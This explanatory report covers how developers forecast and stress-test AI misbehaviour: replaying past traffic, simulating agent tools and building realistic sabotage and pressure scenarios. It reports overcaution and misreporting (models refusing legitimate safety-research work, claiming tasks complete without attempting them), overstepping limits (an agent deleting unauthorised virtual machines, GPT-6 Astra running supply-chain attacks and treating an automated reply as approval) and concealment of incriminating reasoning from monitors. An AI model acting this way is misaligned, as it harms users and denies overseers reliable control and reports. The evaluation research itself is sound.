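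The sample also includes only users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. It excludes temporary chats and traffic from OpenAI employees, ChatGPT Enterprise customers, the programming interface (API) and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The researchers also dropped conversations with file attachments, for technical reasons. People may well behave differently in temporary chats or when they have refused to share their data, so the forecasts apply best to the kinds of traffic in the sample.

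### Forecasts and outcomes

One of the two simpler methods, Challenging Prompts, uses real prompts that OpenAI selected because earlier models had misbehaved on them. The other assumes that each misbehaviour will be exactly as common as it was with the previous model.

Williams and colleagues first tested whether the forecasts got the direction of change right. They compared the replays with Challenging Prompts on forbidden content, in cases where the real rate had changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between releases. The replays were right in 12 of 13 cases (92%), and Challenging Prompts in 7 of 13 (54%). Three of the six misses for Challenging Prompts were ties on extremism, where none of the models gave an unsafe reply to the difficult prompts, though the rate of extremist content in real use rose from 0.8 to 4.6 per 100,000 replies between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. When the researchers included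 smaller changes, the replays had a smaller advantage, getting 20 of 27 directions right compared with 16 of 27 for Challenging Prompts.

The forecast rates were also fairly close to the real rates. Across 60 combinations of category and release, the correlation between the two was 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) gives a median error of a factor of 1.5, so a typical miss would be a forecast of 15 per 100,000 when the real rate is 10.

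The correlation between predicted and observed rates is weak evidence that replays predict well. Some misbehaviours are a hundred times as common as others, and these differences persist from one model to the next, so even a crude forecast will correlate well with the outcomes. Across the 20 GPT-5.4 categories, the published rates give a correlation of about 0.88 for the replays and about 0.87 for a forecast that reuses GPT-5.2's rates.

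The registered test against a baseline that assumes unchanged rates gave a similar result. The replays did better than the baseline in 11 of 20 categories, but their average score was no better (p = 0.66). They did better in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only 3 of the 9 more stable ones. Large changes matter most to a developer, but nobody knows before release which categories will change.

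These are some of the GPT-5.4 results, per 100,000 replies:

| Misbehaviour | GPT-5.2, real rate | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, real rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The replays predicted almost exactly that the rate of lying about tools would more than triple, which shows how useful the method can be. The worst forecast was for calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. That forecast was 21 times too low. It was below GPT-5.2's rate although the real rate had tripled, so a developer who relied on it would have thought the problem was nearly solved.

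The comparison with Challenging Prompts on exact rates was more favourable to the replays. They were closer in 6 of 9 categories, and the difference in average scores was barely significant (p = 0.047). The researchers don't treat this result as confirmatory because they corrected an error in the Challenging Prompts estimates after seeing the outcomes, although the correction favoured Challenging Prompts.

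All these comparisons use the same graders before and after release. If a grader misses half of the fabricated facts in both sets of conversations, the forecast can match the rate measured after release even though both are half the true rate. The post-release check tests whether the replay resembles real use, but the graders need a separate check against human judgment.

### Where the errors came from

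A replay can go wrong because users bring different requests to the new model or because the simulated setting differs from the real product. Williams and colleagues separated these causes by also replaying GPT-5.4's own traffic with GPT-5.4. The full error is then the product of two ratios:

r(5.4 → 5.2) / r(5.4) = [r(5.4 → 5.2) / r(5.4 → 5.4)] × [r(5.4 → 5.4) / r(5.4)]

The first ratio on the right measures the effect of the change in traffic, because its two replays differ only in the source of the prompts. The second measures the effect of the simulated setting, because it compares a replay of GPT-5.4's traffic with GPT-5.4's actual behavior on that traffic. If older prompts halve the rate and an unrealistic setting doubles it, the two effects cancel out and the forecast is exactly right by luck.

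Most of the largest errors, including the one for calculator hacking, came mainly from differences between the simulated setting and the real one. Without those differences, the worst remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5. The researchers suspect that the main cause was software that generated replies differently from the real product, and they say they have since fixed it. This is encouraging because engineers can repair a simulation more easily than they can predict what users will ask in the future.

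But the researchers could make this diagnosis only once GPT-5.4 had its own traffic. Before a release, an evaluator can run the old model on its own replayed traffic and compare the result with its known record. This reveals general faults in the simulation but could miss one that affects only the new model, such as a fault in a tool that the old model rarely used.

Traffic also changes while a model is in use. For the typical category, rates varied more during a single model's deployment than between successive models. Williams and colleagues therefore suggest using the most recent conversations, but they caution that OpenAI was also adjusting the models' standing instructions during these periods.

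### Replaying the work of agents

Replaying a coding agent's work is harder than replaying a chat because the agent acts on files and services outside the conversation. Giving an untested agent access to the company's live database could cause the damage that the evaluator wants to forecast, but without access to any outside files or services, the agent would keep running into errors that don't occur in real work.

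OpenAI's solution is to have a second language model imitate the tools. When the agent runs a command, this simulator writes the response that the real tool would probably have given. Williams and colleagues tried it on about 120,000 Codex sessions by OpenAI employees, and gave the simulator four kinds of help:

- the original session, so that it could repeat the real response to an identical command
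- a copy of the code as it stood at the time, in which it could run commands safely
- a database of past commands and responses
- read-only access to network services

To measure realism, another model judged which of two continuations of the same session was real and which was simulated. Without the extra help, the judge picked the simulated version as real 11.6% of the time. With all four kinds of help, it did so 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. When GPT-5.4 replayed its own sessions in this setting, it also misbehaved at rates similar to those in the real sessions.

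The second result is stronger evidence, because a judge could miss a small difference that strongly affects the agent. Both results come from sessions for which OpenAI had the full state of the code. The simulator also has less information to work from when the new agent acts very differently from the old one, and evaluators often most want to see those cases.

A company could use the same approach to replay its coding agent's repairs. For a repair made during a code freeze, the simulator would respond as the live database did. If the new agent tried to delete records, the evaluator would see the command and no customer would lose data.

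### Checks after later releases

OpenAI now includes these forecasts in its system cards, the safety reports that accompany new models. In the *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), published in April, OpenAI called the method "still experimental" and warned of significant biases in some estimates. By July, in the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), it reported smaller errors from the simulated setting. When it used GPT-5.5 to replay that model's own traffic, the 
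results were off by a median factor of 1.2 for forbidden content and 1.5 for misaligned behaviour.

However, the July card has no proper check of the GPT-5.5 forecasts. OpenAI had changed the simulation so much since April that it couldn't fairly compare the old forecasts with the real rates. This is a serious gap, because readers need the fifth step to judge the other four. A developer could avoid it by keeping a working copy of the old graders and running them again after release.

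For GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest model in that family, OpenAI compared two replays of the same traffic, one by the new model and one by GPT-5.5. This cancels out any fault that affects both replays equally. From this comparison, OpenAI predicted that forbidden sexual content would rise from 0.05% to 0.07% of replies and that bad responses about mental health would fall from 0.03% to 0.02%. OpenAI used a loose significance threshold and did not correct for the number of categories. With 20 categories, up to two could pass by chance.

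Replays of internal coding work suggested that GPT-5.6 Sol would take seriously unwanted actions more often than GPT-5.5. OpenAI's monitoring of employees' real use provided a partial check, showing increases of a similar size. In one real case, a user authorised the agent to delete three virtual machines. When the agent couldn't find them, it turned to three others without asking, stopped their running processes and removed working copies of code. It later acknowledged that some unsaved work may have been lost. OpenAI describes the absolute rates as low. In the earlier comparison of GPT-5.5 with GPT-5.4, actions of this severity made up 0.01% of the replayed work of both models. At that rate, a company with 100,000 sessions a year could expect about 10 such actions.

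OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a simulation of more than 54,000 internal Codex tasks, in which GPT-6 Astra received about half as many flags for more severe misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. It also reports that Astra is less likely to reveal incriminating information in its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before acting. OpenAI has used graders that read this reasoning to find misaligned behaviour in its replays. The fall in flags may reflect better behaviour, as OpenAI's other tests suggest, but some of it could come from misbehaviour that has become harder to detect.

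### Public conversations for outside evaluators

Independent evaluators don't have access to OpenAI's private conversations, but they can use WildChat, a public collection of 1 million conversations from April 2023 to May 2024. Contributors got free access to older ChatGPT models and agreed to have their chats published without their names.

Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 each write a new final reply to 100,000 WildChat conversations. The resulting estimates of failure rates were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for estimates from recent private traffic. The WildChat estimates also predicted which of two models would do better 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Conversations that are two or three years old therefore provide a useful signal, but one too weak to settle a close comparison between two models.

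*Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) extended the test to five OpenAI models and 19 categories. The predicted and real rates had a correlation of 0.65, and 95% of the predictions were within a factor of about 11 of the real rate. An outsider could therefore tell a common failure from a very rare one, but if the predicted rate was 10 per 100,000, the real rate could easily be 2 or 50.

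The replays caught at least one fault, calculator hacking, that the old conversations could not have contained because GPT-5.1 was the first model to show it. The rate on WildChat prompts was similar to the rate in real use. For the six categories most closely related to agents' work, such as lying about tools or misrepresenting finished work, the estimation errors were on average about 37 times as large as for the other categories. WildChat consists mostly of short chats, and 3% of the sampled conversations contain only a greeting, so it has little in common with agents' tasks such as repairing an update script overnight.

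Outsiders usually can't see a model's chain of thought. Hiding it from the grader raised the average error for misaligned behaviour only slightly, from a factor of 3.6 to 4.0, but roughly tripled the error for concealed uncertainty. Concealed uncertainty depends on what information the model had when it gave a confident answer, which is hard to judge from the answer alone.

Because the prompts are public, outsiders can also use them to compare developers. Sheahan and Carroll gave 10,000 WildChat prompts to 15 models from four companies and used GPT-5.4 to flag misaligned replies. Eleven of the models also had published scores from Petri, an Anthropic tool that tests models in invented high-stakes situations. For those models, the WildChat and Petri rankings were almost identical. Everyday conversations may reveal a model's tendency to misbehave when much is at stake, or common faults, such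 as making things up, may largely determine the Petri scores too. Sheahan and Carroll say they don't know which explanation is right, so a good WildChat ranking shouldn't replace a stress test.

### How rare is too rare?

Even a perfect replay is limited by the size of the sample. Suppose a model fails in a share p of conversations. The chance of seeing no failures in n independent conversations is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives an upper bound on the failure rate, with 95% confidence, of:

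p ≈ 3 / n

If 100,000 replayed conversations contain no failures, the failure rate is probably below 3 in 100,000, but it may not be zero.

A failure that occurs only in one rare kind of situation is harder still to find, because the sample has to include that situation first. If it arises once in 10 million conversations, a sample of 100,000 has about a 1% chance of including it:

| Conversations replayed | Upper bound if none fails | Chance of including a 1-in-10-million situation |
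|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1 in 3,300 | 0.1% |
| 100,000 | 1 in 33,000 | 1% |
| 1 million | 1 in 330,000 | 10% |
| 30 million | 1 in 10 million | 95% |

A situation that arises once in 10 million conversations would occur about 100 times a month in a product with a billion monthly conversations, but a test of 100,000 conversations would almost certainly miss it.

These figures assume that the grader recognises every failure. If it catches only half, the upper bound doubles to 6/n. They also assume that the conversations are independent, so 1,000 near-identical requests from one user provide much less evidence than 1,000 requests from different people. And if the model misbehaves in only one in ten of the rare situations, the evaluator needs about ten times as many conversations to observe a failure as if it misbehaved in all of them.

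OpenAI says that its experiments could not be expected to measure behaviours rarer than about 1 in 200,000 messages. Even at that rate, a sample of 200,000 would contain no examples 37% of the time. Finding a new kind of misbehaviour takes more examples, because the audit has to recognise it without a description. In the GPT-5.4 study, Williams and colleagues assumed that the audit would notice any new kind that appeared at least 10 times. With about 700,000 conversations, this let them rule out new kinds of misaligned behaviour more common than about 1 in 35,000. There is little evidence for that assumption. Their audit would have found calculator hacking before the release of GPT-5.1, but that behaviour was fairly common and was the only such case in the period they studied.

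An upper bound is less reassuring when the failure is more severe. If the company replays a year's 100,000 coding sessions without a failure, the result is still compatible with up to three failures a year. Three badly worded bug reports wouldn't matter, but three deleted customer databases could ruin the company. Replays can show that a severe failure isn't frequent and catch one that has become common in a new model, but they can't show that a severe failure is rare enough to accept.

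Evaluators can improve their chances of seeing a failure by replaying more of the dangerous situations, then adjusting the estimate for how often those situations really occur, as with the code freeze. Williams and colleagues suggest this for future versions of their method. It works only if the records contain such situations and someone can identify them. Old conversations can't show what a model will do with a tool that no earlier model had, and a model that misbehaves only in response to a particular hidden signal will pass every replay without that signal.

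The records can also have gaps where the risk is greatest. In the scenario that Maria and Jonas disagree about, the agent learns of its replacement while logging is off. The company may have had 40 such sessions last year, but without logs of the agent's commands it can't faithfully replay any of them. The evaluators will have to build that scenario by hand.

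## Building realistic scenarios where no usage data exists

Evaluators can't replay many scenarios from usage data, including the replacement notice with the missing logs. Outsiders have no records of models working on an AI company's safety research, and models probably don't yet do the most sensitive parts of that work. Souly and colleagues therefore had to invent the company, its employees and its files for their tests at the UK AI Security Institute.

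### Simulating an AI company

They started from Petri, the testing tool that Anthropic has used to assess every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5. Petri doesn't need working software for the tested model to interact with, because an *evaluator model* reads a description of the scenario and writes everything the tested model sees, including its standing instructions, the users' messages and the output of its tools. If the tested model opens a file, the evaluator model makes up the contents. The evaluator model can also roll the conversation back and try another approach.

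Without more guidance, the evaluator model may invent suspiciously convenient tools or obviously fake output, which can reveal that the scenario is simulated. Souly and colleagues therefore studied the requests that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, sends to the company's servers. They then imitated its instructions and tools in their own *scaffold*, the software that surrounds a model. In this scaffold, the tested model appeared to be an internal version of Claude Code for Anthropic's staff.

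These are some of the settings for the four factors in each scenario:

| Factor | Examples of settings |
|---|---|
| Research motivation | Make models less inclined to preserve themselves; make them better at maths |
| Research activity | Write training data; summarise experiments; choose monitors for live traffic |
| Replacement threat | The research concerns the tested model itself, or a different model |
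| Autonomy | The model works alone, or with a user |

In one combination, the model works alone on training data that will make its own future version less inclined to preserve itself. It could sabotage the project by writing weak examples. To find out whether the threat matters, the evaluator reruns the scenario with only the name of the model to be trained changed. Some threat may remain, because the tested model could assume that the other model will replace it.

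The evaluator model also makes it hard to change just one factor. The researchers instructed it to get the tested model to sabotage the task without refusing, so it sometimes made harmless tasks look worse. For example, it turned a project to improve maths skills into one that taught models to solve pupils' homework instead of helping the pupils learn, and the tested models sometimes refused. When the researchers removed this pressure from the instructions, refusals fell for Sonnet 4.5 but rose slightly for the pre-release version of Opus 4.5. Anyone comparing two versions of a scenario should therefore read what the evaluator model wrote in each.

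### Refusals and the search for sabotage

Souly and colleagues found no confirmed cases of sabotage, so they had no real examples for tuning the automated grader and relied on people to review transcripts. The reviewers could have missed subtle sabotage that the grader didn't flag.

Sonnet 4.5 and the pre-release Opus 4.5 often refused the work. Sometimes they objected to its aim, for example by arguing that a model's self-preservation was valid in certain circumstances. They also objected to taking part in their own training without human approval, or to making changes that would affect live products. GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 refused much less often. When Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 worked alone, they frequently reported the task as complete without attempting it, though they occasionally started work after two or three automatic reminders.

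The researchers saw similar refusals in their own work. Sonnet 4.5 wouldn't help format the descriptions of the test scenarios. In another project, it refused to help edit transcripts so that the models being tested would say they were in real use. It agreed after a researcher wrote a file explaining why the work mattered, but Opus 4.5 still refused. These are only two anecdotes, but they suggest that the refusals weren't just a product of the simulation.

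Refusals weaken the search for sabotage, because a model that declines a task doesn't show how it would have carried it out. The tests also left out other routes to harm, such as hidden flaws in ordinary code. *Investigating models for misalignment*, UK AISI's summary of the study, describes a key next step as using methods that search for failures while keeping the scenarios realistic.

### Comparing simulated sessions with real ones

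To check the simulation, the researchers compared it with real sessions from their own institute's work with Claude Code. A language model summarised the task in each session, and the evaluator model then simulated the same task in the new scaffold. This gave them real tasks in a real environment, real tasks in a simulated environment, and sabotage scenarios in a simulated environment.

Each model was shown a real session and a simulated one and asked which was more likely to come from a test. On ordinary tasks, the pre-release Opus 4.5 did best, with 62% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%. Most of the models scored below 50%. Low scores don't necessarily show that a model couldn't tell the sessions apart, because a model that scored 30% would be detecting a difference and labelling it backwards. The comparison also has a small flaw. Sonnet 4.5 had produced all the real sessions, while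 each model judged simulated sessions it had produced itself, so differences in style could have helped or misled the models other than Sonnet 4.5.

The new scaffold also made the sabotage scenarios more realistic. Sonnet 4.5 compared them with versions from the original Petri and judged the new ones less test-like 74% of the time. But the models could still distinguish these scenarios from real sessions, and their explanations often cited the high stakes and sensitive subject.

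### Suspicious tasks and suspicious surroundings

Souly and colleagues distinguish two causes of evaluation awareness. *Environment-driven* awareness comes from a poor simulation, such as a tool that returns impossible output or a user who writes like a machine. *Task-driven* awareness comes from the task itself. For example, a request to weaken a model's self-preservation might look like a test even if every file and colleague were real.

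An evaluator should try to remove environment-driven awareness, because real use won't contain the same mistakes. Task-driven awareness may do no harm, because if the real task would make the model equally suspicious, its behaviour in the test can still match its behaviour in use.

Suppose the coding agent never sabotages a repair when it suspects a test, but sabotages 10% of the runs where it doesn't. If it is suspicious in 30% of test runs, the evaluator will measure a sabotage rate of 7%. That is the right forecast if real replacement notices also make the agent suspicious 30% of the time. If they make it suspicious only 5% of the time, the real rate will be 9.5%.

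Some evidence suggests that real situations can look like tests. In *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026) had Sonnet 4.5 compare pairs of real conversations, and it tended to pick the ones with harmful requests as tests. When Sonnet 4.5 and the smaller Haiku 4.5 answered real harmful requests from WildChat, they mentioned a possible test about 1% of the time. Models therefore sometimes suspect a test in real use, but this low rate doesn't show that they do so as often as in sabotage scenarios. A model that did safety research every day might also stop treating such requests as unusual.

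### Counting mentions of a test

In scenarios built by Souly and colleagues, models mentioned that they might be in a test more often when they reasoned before answering. The rate rose from 12.7% to 17.1% for the pre-release Opus 4.5 and from 26.5% to 36.3% for Sonnet 4.5. Opus 4.1 generally mentioned tests less often than either. GPT-5 never mentioned them, but the researchers couldn't read its reasoning, and it wrote little other text while using tools.

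These rates also depend on how evaluators count mentions of a test. The evaluator model often rolls a conversation back when the tested model becomes suspicious, which creates several branches. Suppose the coding agent mentions a test in the first two of three branches. Evaluators could record that it mentioned a test in at least one branch, that it did so in two thirds of them, or that it did not do so in the last one. Souly and colleagues reported all three measures separately. Counting only the last branch makes a scenario look more convincing, because the evaluator model has already abandoned the attempts that failed.

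In *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*, Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues (2026) treat a model's unprompted mentions of being tested as a lower bound on its awareness of being tested, and its accuracy when asked directly as closer to an upper bound. A model that can recognize a test when asked may never check for one during ordinary work.

Neither measure shows whether awareness changes behaviour, and the research is mixed. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites experiments in which adding or removing thoughts about a test from a model's reasoning changed how often it acted covertly. It also cites work on openly available reasoning models in which similar edits had little or no effect on their answers. According to research cited in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*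 (2026), recognising a test and acting on that recognition are separate abilities. The same paper mentions an outside evaluator who declined to give an alignment assessment because the model appeared to recognise the test. Declining is cautious, but evaluators who always did so would soon have few capable models left to assess.

### The realism win rate

Kissane and colleagues show a judge model one transcript from a test and one from real use, and ask it which is more realistic. The *realism win rate* is the share of pairs in which the judge picks the test. A rate of 50% means that the judge can't tell them apart, and 0% means that it spots the test every time. The measure doesn't depend on whether the tested model says that it suspects a test. Comparing pairs works better than asking for a score out of 10, because Sonnet 4.5 sometimes confidently labelled real coding sessions as tests.

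The researchers tried the measure on five debugging tasks designed to show whether a model would tamper with software tests. Each task included a test that no repair could pass, and the user told the model not to change the tests. In some runs, the researchers gave the evaluator model a library of real instructions, tool definitions and code to build from. This raised the average realism win rate from 4.6% to 32.8%, and the judge flagged the code as "too clean" much less often. The more realistic sessions didn't significantly change how often Sonnet 4.5 tampered with the tests. Awareness may have had little effect on this behaviour, or the sessions may still not have been realistic enough to change it.

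Real material helped much less when the task itself was suspicious. In another scenario, the tested model learned that a newer version would replace it and had a chance to stop its own shutdown. The win rate stayed near zero even with the library. Rewriting the scenario in more detail raised the win rate to 15.0%, and adding the library to the rewritten version raised it to 19.3%. Evaluators building the coding agent's replacement scenario should therefore add detail to the story before improving the files.

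The win rate has several weaknesses:

- **It depends on the real transcripts in the comparison.** Kissane and colleagues used sets of only 25 to 30. If these contain nothing but routine coding, the judge can pick out the test by its high stakes alone.
- **A low score doesn't identify the cause.** Real conversations with harmful requests also lose to ordinary ones, so an evaluator can't tell from the score whether the task or the simulation is at fault.
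- **It can produce contradictory rankings.** In one comparison by Ahlqvist and colleagues, a new method beat ordinary Petri 59.2% of the time when the judge compared their transcripts directly. Against real transcripts of the same tasks, however, the new method won only 13.6% of the time and ordinary Petri won 15.8%.

The first two problems are smaller when the task is the same in both transcripts. Ahlqvist and colleagues took the opening request from 50 real Claude Code sessions and had the evaluator model simulate the rest of each session. The best single method of improving realism had a win rate below 20%, meaning that Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.8 still identified the real session more than 80% of the time. The sessions and scaffolds differ from those of Souly and colleagues, so the results aren't directly comparable with the earlier 62%. Still, evaluators shouldn't assume that a simulation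 that passed as real with models in 2025 will do so with newer ones.

### Ways to make a scenario more realistic

The approach that takes the least effort is to catch unrealistic messages before the tested model sees them. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) added a realism filter, a model that checks each step by the evaluator model and sends it back for a rewrite if it looks implausible. On Claude models, the filter reduced signs of evaluation awareness by a median of 37.2%. Rewriting the scenarios by hand reduced them by 21.7%, and combining the two reduced them by 47.3%. These are relative reductions, so a 37.2% drop would take a rate of 30% down to about 19%. They count only awareness that the model expresses, and Anthropic had no concrete evidence of how much unexpressed awareness had fallen.

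The changes also made some tests less effective. Opportunities for misbehaviour came later and among more routine material, so some models missed or ignored them. If the coding agent never opens the file with the replacement notice, its honest repair doesn't show how it would respond to the notice. Before counting a run, evaluators need to check that the agent has read the notice.

Evaluators can also start from real work. LURE, a method by Igor Ivanov and David Africa, replays a real agent session and adds a test request at the end. Ahlqvist and colleagues describe the result as approaching the realism of genuine conversations. The company could take a real overnight repair and add a request to install the agent's replacement. Only that request would be invented, although it could still make the agent suspicious. The method needs records of similar work, which an evaluator may not have for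 a new product.

Ahlqvist and colleagues developed two further methods. *Critique refinement* uses extra computation on every message from the evaluator model:

1. The evaluator model drafts its next message.
2. A copy of the tested model explains what makes the draft look like a test.
3. The evaluator model revises the draft.
4. A copy of the tested model compares the two versions and keeps the more realistic one.

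In the main experiment, the researchers ran four such chains in parallel, each with two rounds of revision, then chose among the four results in a knockout contest.

The other method, DISH, puts the tested model inside a real coding scaffold. As Meridian Labs' *Dish* explains, the model sees the same instructions and tool definitions as in actual use. The evaluator model still plays the user and makes up the tools' responses. The two methods raised the realism win rate as follows:

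| Tested model | Critique refinement, 149 varied scenarios | DISH, 24 coding scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 | 10% to 26% | 9% to 21% |
| Opus 4.8 | 2% to 7% | 2% to 3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 1% to 6% | 0.1% to 3% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 14% to 23% | 1% to 3% |

DISH's gains are statistically significant only on Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5. In these coding scenarios, combining DISH with critique refinement worked better than either alone, but GPT-5.5 reached only 9% even with both. Critique refinement also reduced how often models mentioned a test, while DISH made little difference.

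The judge in these comparisons was usually another copy of the tested model, which had also helped to improve the messages. The methods might therefore have succeeded only by matching that model's preferences. For the coding scenarios, Ahlqvist and colleagues had Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 judge each other's sessions, and both methods still produced gains.

### When realism changes the test

Critique refinement can also lead the evaluator model away from the behaviour it is meant to test. A grader's score for how closely the tests of GPT-5.5 followed their instructions fell from 0.88 to 0.73 on a scale from 0 to 1. GPT-5.5's feedback caused the drop, since only about 9% of its critiques mentioned the purpose of the test, compared with 49% of Opus 4.8's. The gains in realism persisted in scenarios that stayed close to their instructions, so they weren't just a result of this drift.

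Making a test more realistic can also make it easier, even if its purpose stays the same. In one scenario, GPT-5.5 monitored emissions at a power station. In the original version, it found evidence of falsified reports, and a director ordered it to stand down. It overrode the order and sent an alert to the regulator. In the more realistic version, nobody ordered it to stand down, no emissions exceeded the legal limit, and the manager was available. GPT-5.5 raised one alert through the approved channel and left the decision to management. An evaluator who saw only the scores might conclude that GPT-5.5 behaves better when a situation seems real, although the more realistic version gave it a much easier choice.

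Sonnet 4.6, by contrast, usually refused blunt harmful requests in the original tests but went along with them more often when they came as routine work from a believable colleague. Ahlqvist and colleagues found that critique refinement had made the tests less direct and more gradual for every model, but that the models responded differently. They also cite Gram, a similar testing framework for Google's Gemini agents, in which more realistic surroundings and fewer nudges to misbehave reduced measured sabotage to near zero. Making tests more realistic can therefore raise or lower the measured rate of misbehaviour.

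Critique refinement carries a further risk because the tested model helps design its own test. A model with hidden aims could give feedback that leaves clues for the copy under test. Ahlqvist and colleagues saw no signs of this and think they would probably detect it in current models, but they didn't test for it. An evaluator could use a different model for the feedback, but would learn less about what the tested model finds suspicious.

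Evaluators could also use the extra computation to make more attempts. With a similar amount of computation, Ahlqvist and colleagues let the evaluator model take 235 turns instead of 30 and try several branches. The worst branch showed more concerning behaviour than critique refinement produced, but it was much less realistic. Current models rarely seem to behave well just because they recognise a test, so making more attempts is the better way to find misbehaviour in them. Realism matters more when evaluators want to rely on a result that shows no misbehaviour.

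## Designing stress tests and reading their results

A useful scenario tests something the company relies on when it says the coding agent is safe to use. An evaluator could invent thousands of unlikely situations for the agent, but most would teach the company very little.

### Starting from a safety argument

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan et al., 2025) describes how Google DeepMind stress-tests its safeguards against misuse, where a person deliberately uses a model to cause harm. The developer first writes a detailed argument for why its safeguards reduce the risk to an adequate level. It then identifies the argument's key assumptions, and testers search for a situation in which one of them fails. The researchers expect to run similar stress tests for misalignment.

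For the coding agent, the argument might run like this:

1. The agent gives a true account of every change it makes.
2. An engineer reads the account before the update goes out.
3. The engineer will therefore stop a harmful change from reaching customers.

Much of this depends on the agent's honesty, especially if a busy engineer reads the agent's account and only skims the code. The evaluator therefore looks for a situation in which the agent would misreport a change. The note about the agent's replacement is a good candidate because it gives the agent a possible motive. A 500-page bug report might make the agent fail more often, but it wouldn't test the argument if the agent admitted its failures.

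If the agent does give a false account, the company has to repair the argument, perhaps by adding a program that compares each account with the actual changes. The new argument then depends on that program, which becomes the next thing to test.

Real attackers may put in much more effort than testers can. Shah and colleagues therefore give their red team extra advantages, such as full knowledge of the safeguards or a weakened version of them. They also recommend separating the red team from the people who build the safeguards, because the two groups could otherwise share blind spots. Testing is similarly limited when there is no attacker, since an agent with 100,000 sessions a year will meet far more situations than its evaluators can try. Evaluators can partly compensate by making their test situations harsher.

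### Choosing the pressure and its strength

*PropensityBench* (Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues, 2025) increases the pressure on an agent in fixed steps. Each of its 979 basic scenarios gives the agent a task and two tools that can complete it, one safe and one dangerous. The agent's instructions forbid using the dangerous tool and explain the harm it would do. The scenarios cover cybersecurity, biosecurity, chemical security and self-proliferation, in which a model copies or spreads itself. All the tools are simulated.

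The safe tool returns an error every time, and the agent learns that it didn't cause the error and can't fix it. It can keep trying, give up or use the forbidden tool. If it holds out, it receives up to 12 messages of increasing pressure, from increasingly senior people. Sehwag and colleagues run every scenario with six kinds of pressure, which makes 5,874 tests. Each kind combines five elements, one of which appears here:

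| Pressure | Mildest setting used | Harshest setting used |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Deadline more than six months away | Less than an hour left |
| Money | Revenue falls by 1–5% | Revenue falls by more than 95% |
| Self-preservation | Rumours that the agent will be replaced | Replacement is imminent |
| Power | Influence over less than 5% of the organisation | Influence over nearly all of it |
| Scarce resources | At least 95% of computing power left | Less than 1% left |
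| Weak oversight | People review at least 80% of actions | People review only catastrophes |

Sehwag and colleagues call the last of these "evaluation awareness", but it concerns how closely people watch the agent, not whether the agent recognises that it is being tested.

The score is the share of scenarios in which the agent uses the forbidden tool at any point. Under the full range of pressure, the average across models was 46.9%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 79.0%. Without pressure, most models scored low. OpenAI's o3 scored about 2.2%, for example, but the small open model Qwen 3 8B scored about 57.8%. When asked directly, the models called the forbidden tools unsafe more than 99% of the time, so their answers poorly predicted their actions.

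OpenAI's o4-mini also used the forbidden tool in 59.3% of scenarios when its name sounded harmless, compared with 15.8% when the name sounded harmful. The description and warnings were the same, so the model seems to have relied heavily on the alarming name. A company could easily give a dangerous tool a harmless-sounding name, which makes this result more relevant to ordinary use than the results from threats of bankruptcy.

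The rise under pressure is harder to interpret. An agent has up to 12 turns before the first pressure message but up to 156 in the full test, during which it repeatedly sees the safe tool fail. Some agents may switch tools because of these failures rather than the pressure. An evaluator could check this by sending a comparison group the same number of neutral reminders.

Graded pressure shows how far from normal use an agent has to be before it fails. If the coding agent breaks a rule when the deadline is six months away, the company has a problem in everyday use. The company has more time to respond if the agent breaks the rule only when a board member writes that the company will collapse within the hour. Sehwag and colleagues found that many failures came as soon as the pressure began, so evaluators shouldn't dismiss these results as reactions to extreme threats.

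### Removing safeguards

Evaluators can test a model with its safeguards on to see what could happen to customers, or with them off to see what the model would do if they failed. In September 2026, UK AISI published a test of GPT-6 Astra without its cyber classifiers, the filters that normally block harmful hacking activity. The model carried out a security test in a simulation, and the researchers checked whether it attacked software outside the permitted scope.

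According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026), Astra completed a supply-chain attack, which plants harmful code in software that other people use, in 29.2% of runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% and GPT-5.5 in none. Astra also created fake identities to deceive simulated developers. UK AISI then tried clearer instructions, which limited the test to a named set of local systems. Astra still occasionally completed attacks on simulated internet targets, so unclear instructions can't explain all of its behaviour.

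Astra often asked for permission before attacking, which the two older models never did. An automated reply told it to use its best judgement, and it sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. A human supervisor could have refused. The 29.2% figure therefore applies to Astra with no classifiers and nobody available to stop it. A company that lets agents work overnight might unintentionally leave them with nobody to stop them.

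UK AISI considered simulation awareness the main limitation, because Astra may have noticed the environment wasn't real and behaved differently. The institute still thought the model might attempt such attacks outside a simulation. OpenAI's standard safeguards are designed to block these attacks, so the result mainly shows how much depends on those safeguards.

Evaluators also remove safeguards when they test capability. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes a simulated company network that GPT-6 Astra and the newer GPT-6.2 Astra broke into in every completed run. The network had no security staff responding to attacks, and a configuration mistake gave the models an easier start than UK AISI had intended. But the institute noted that the models could have done better with a larger budget or a human guiding them. A capability test without safeguards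 can therefore overstate the danger to a well-defended company and still understate what the model can do.

### Counting attempts

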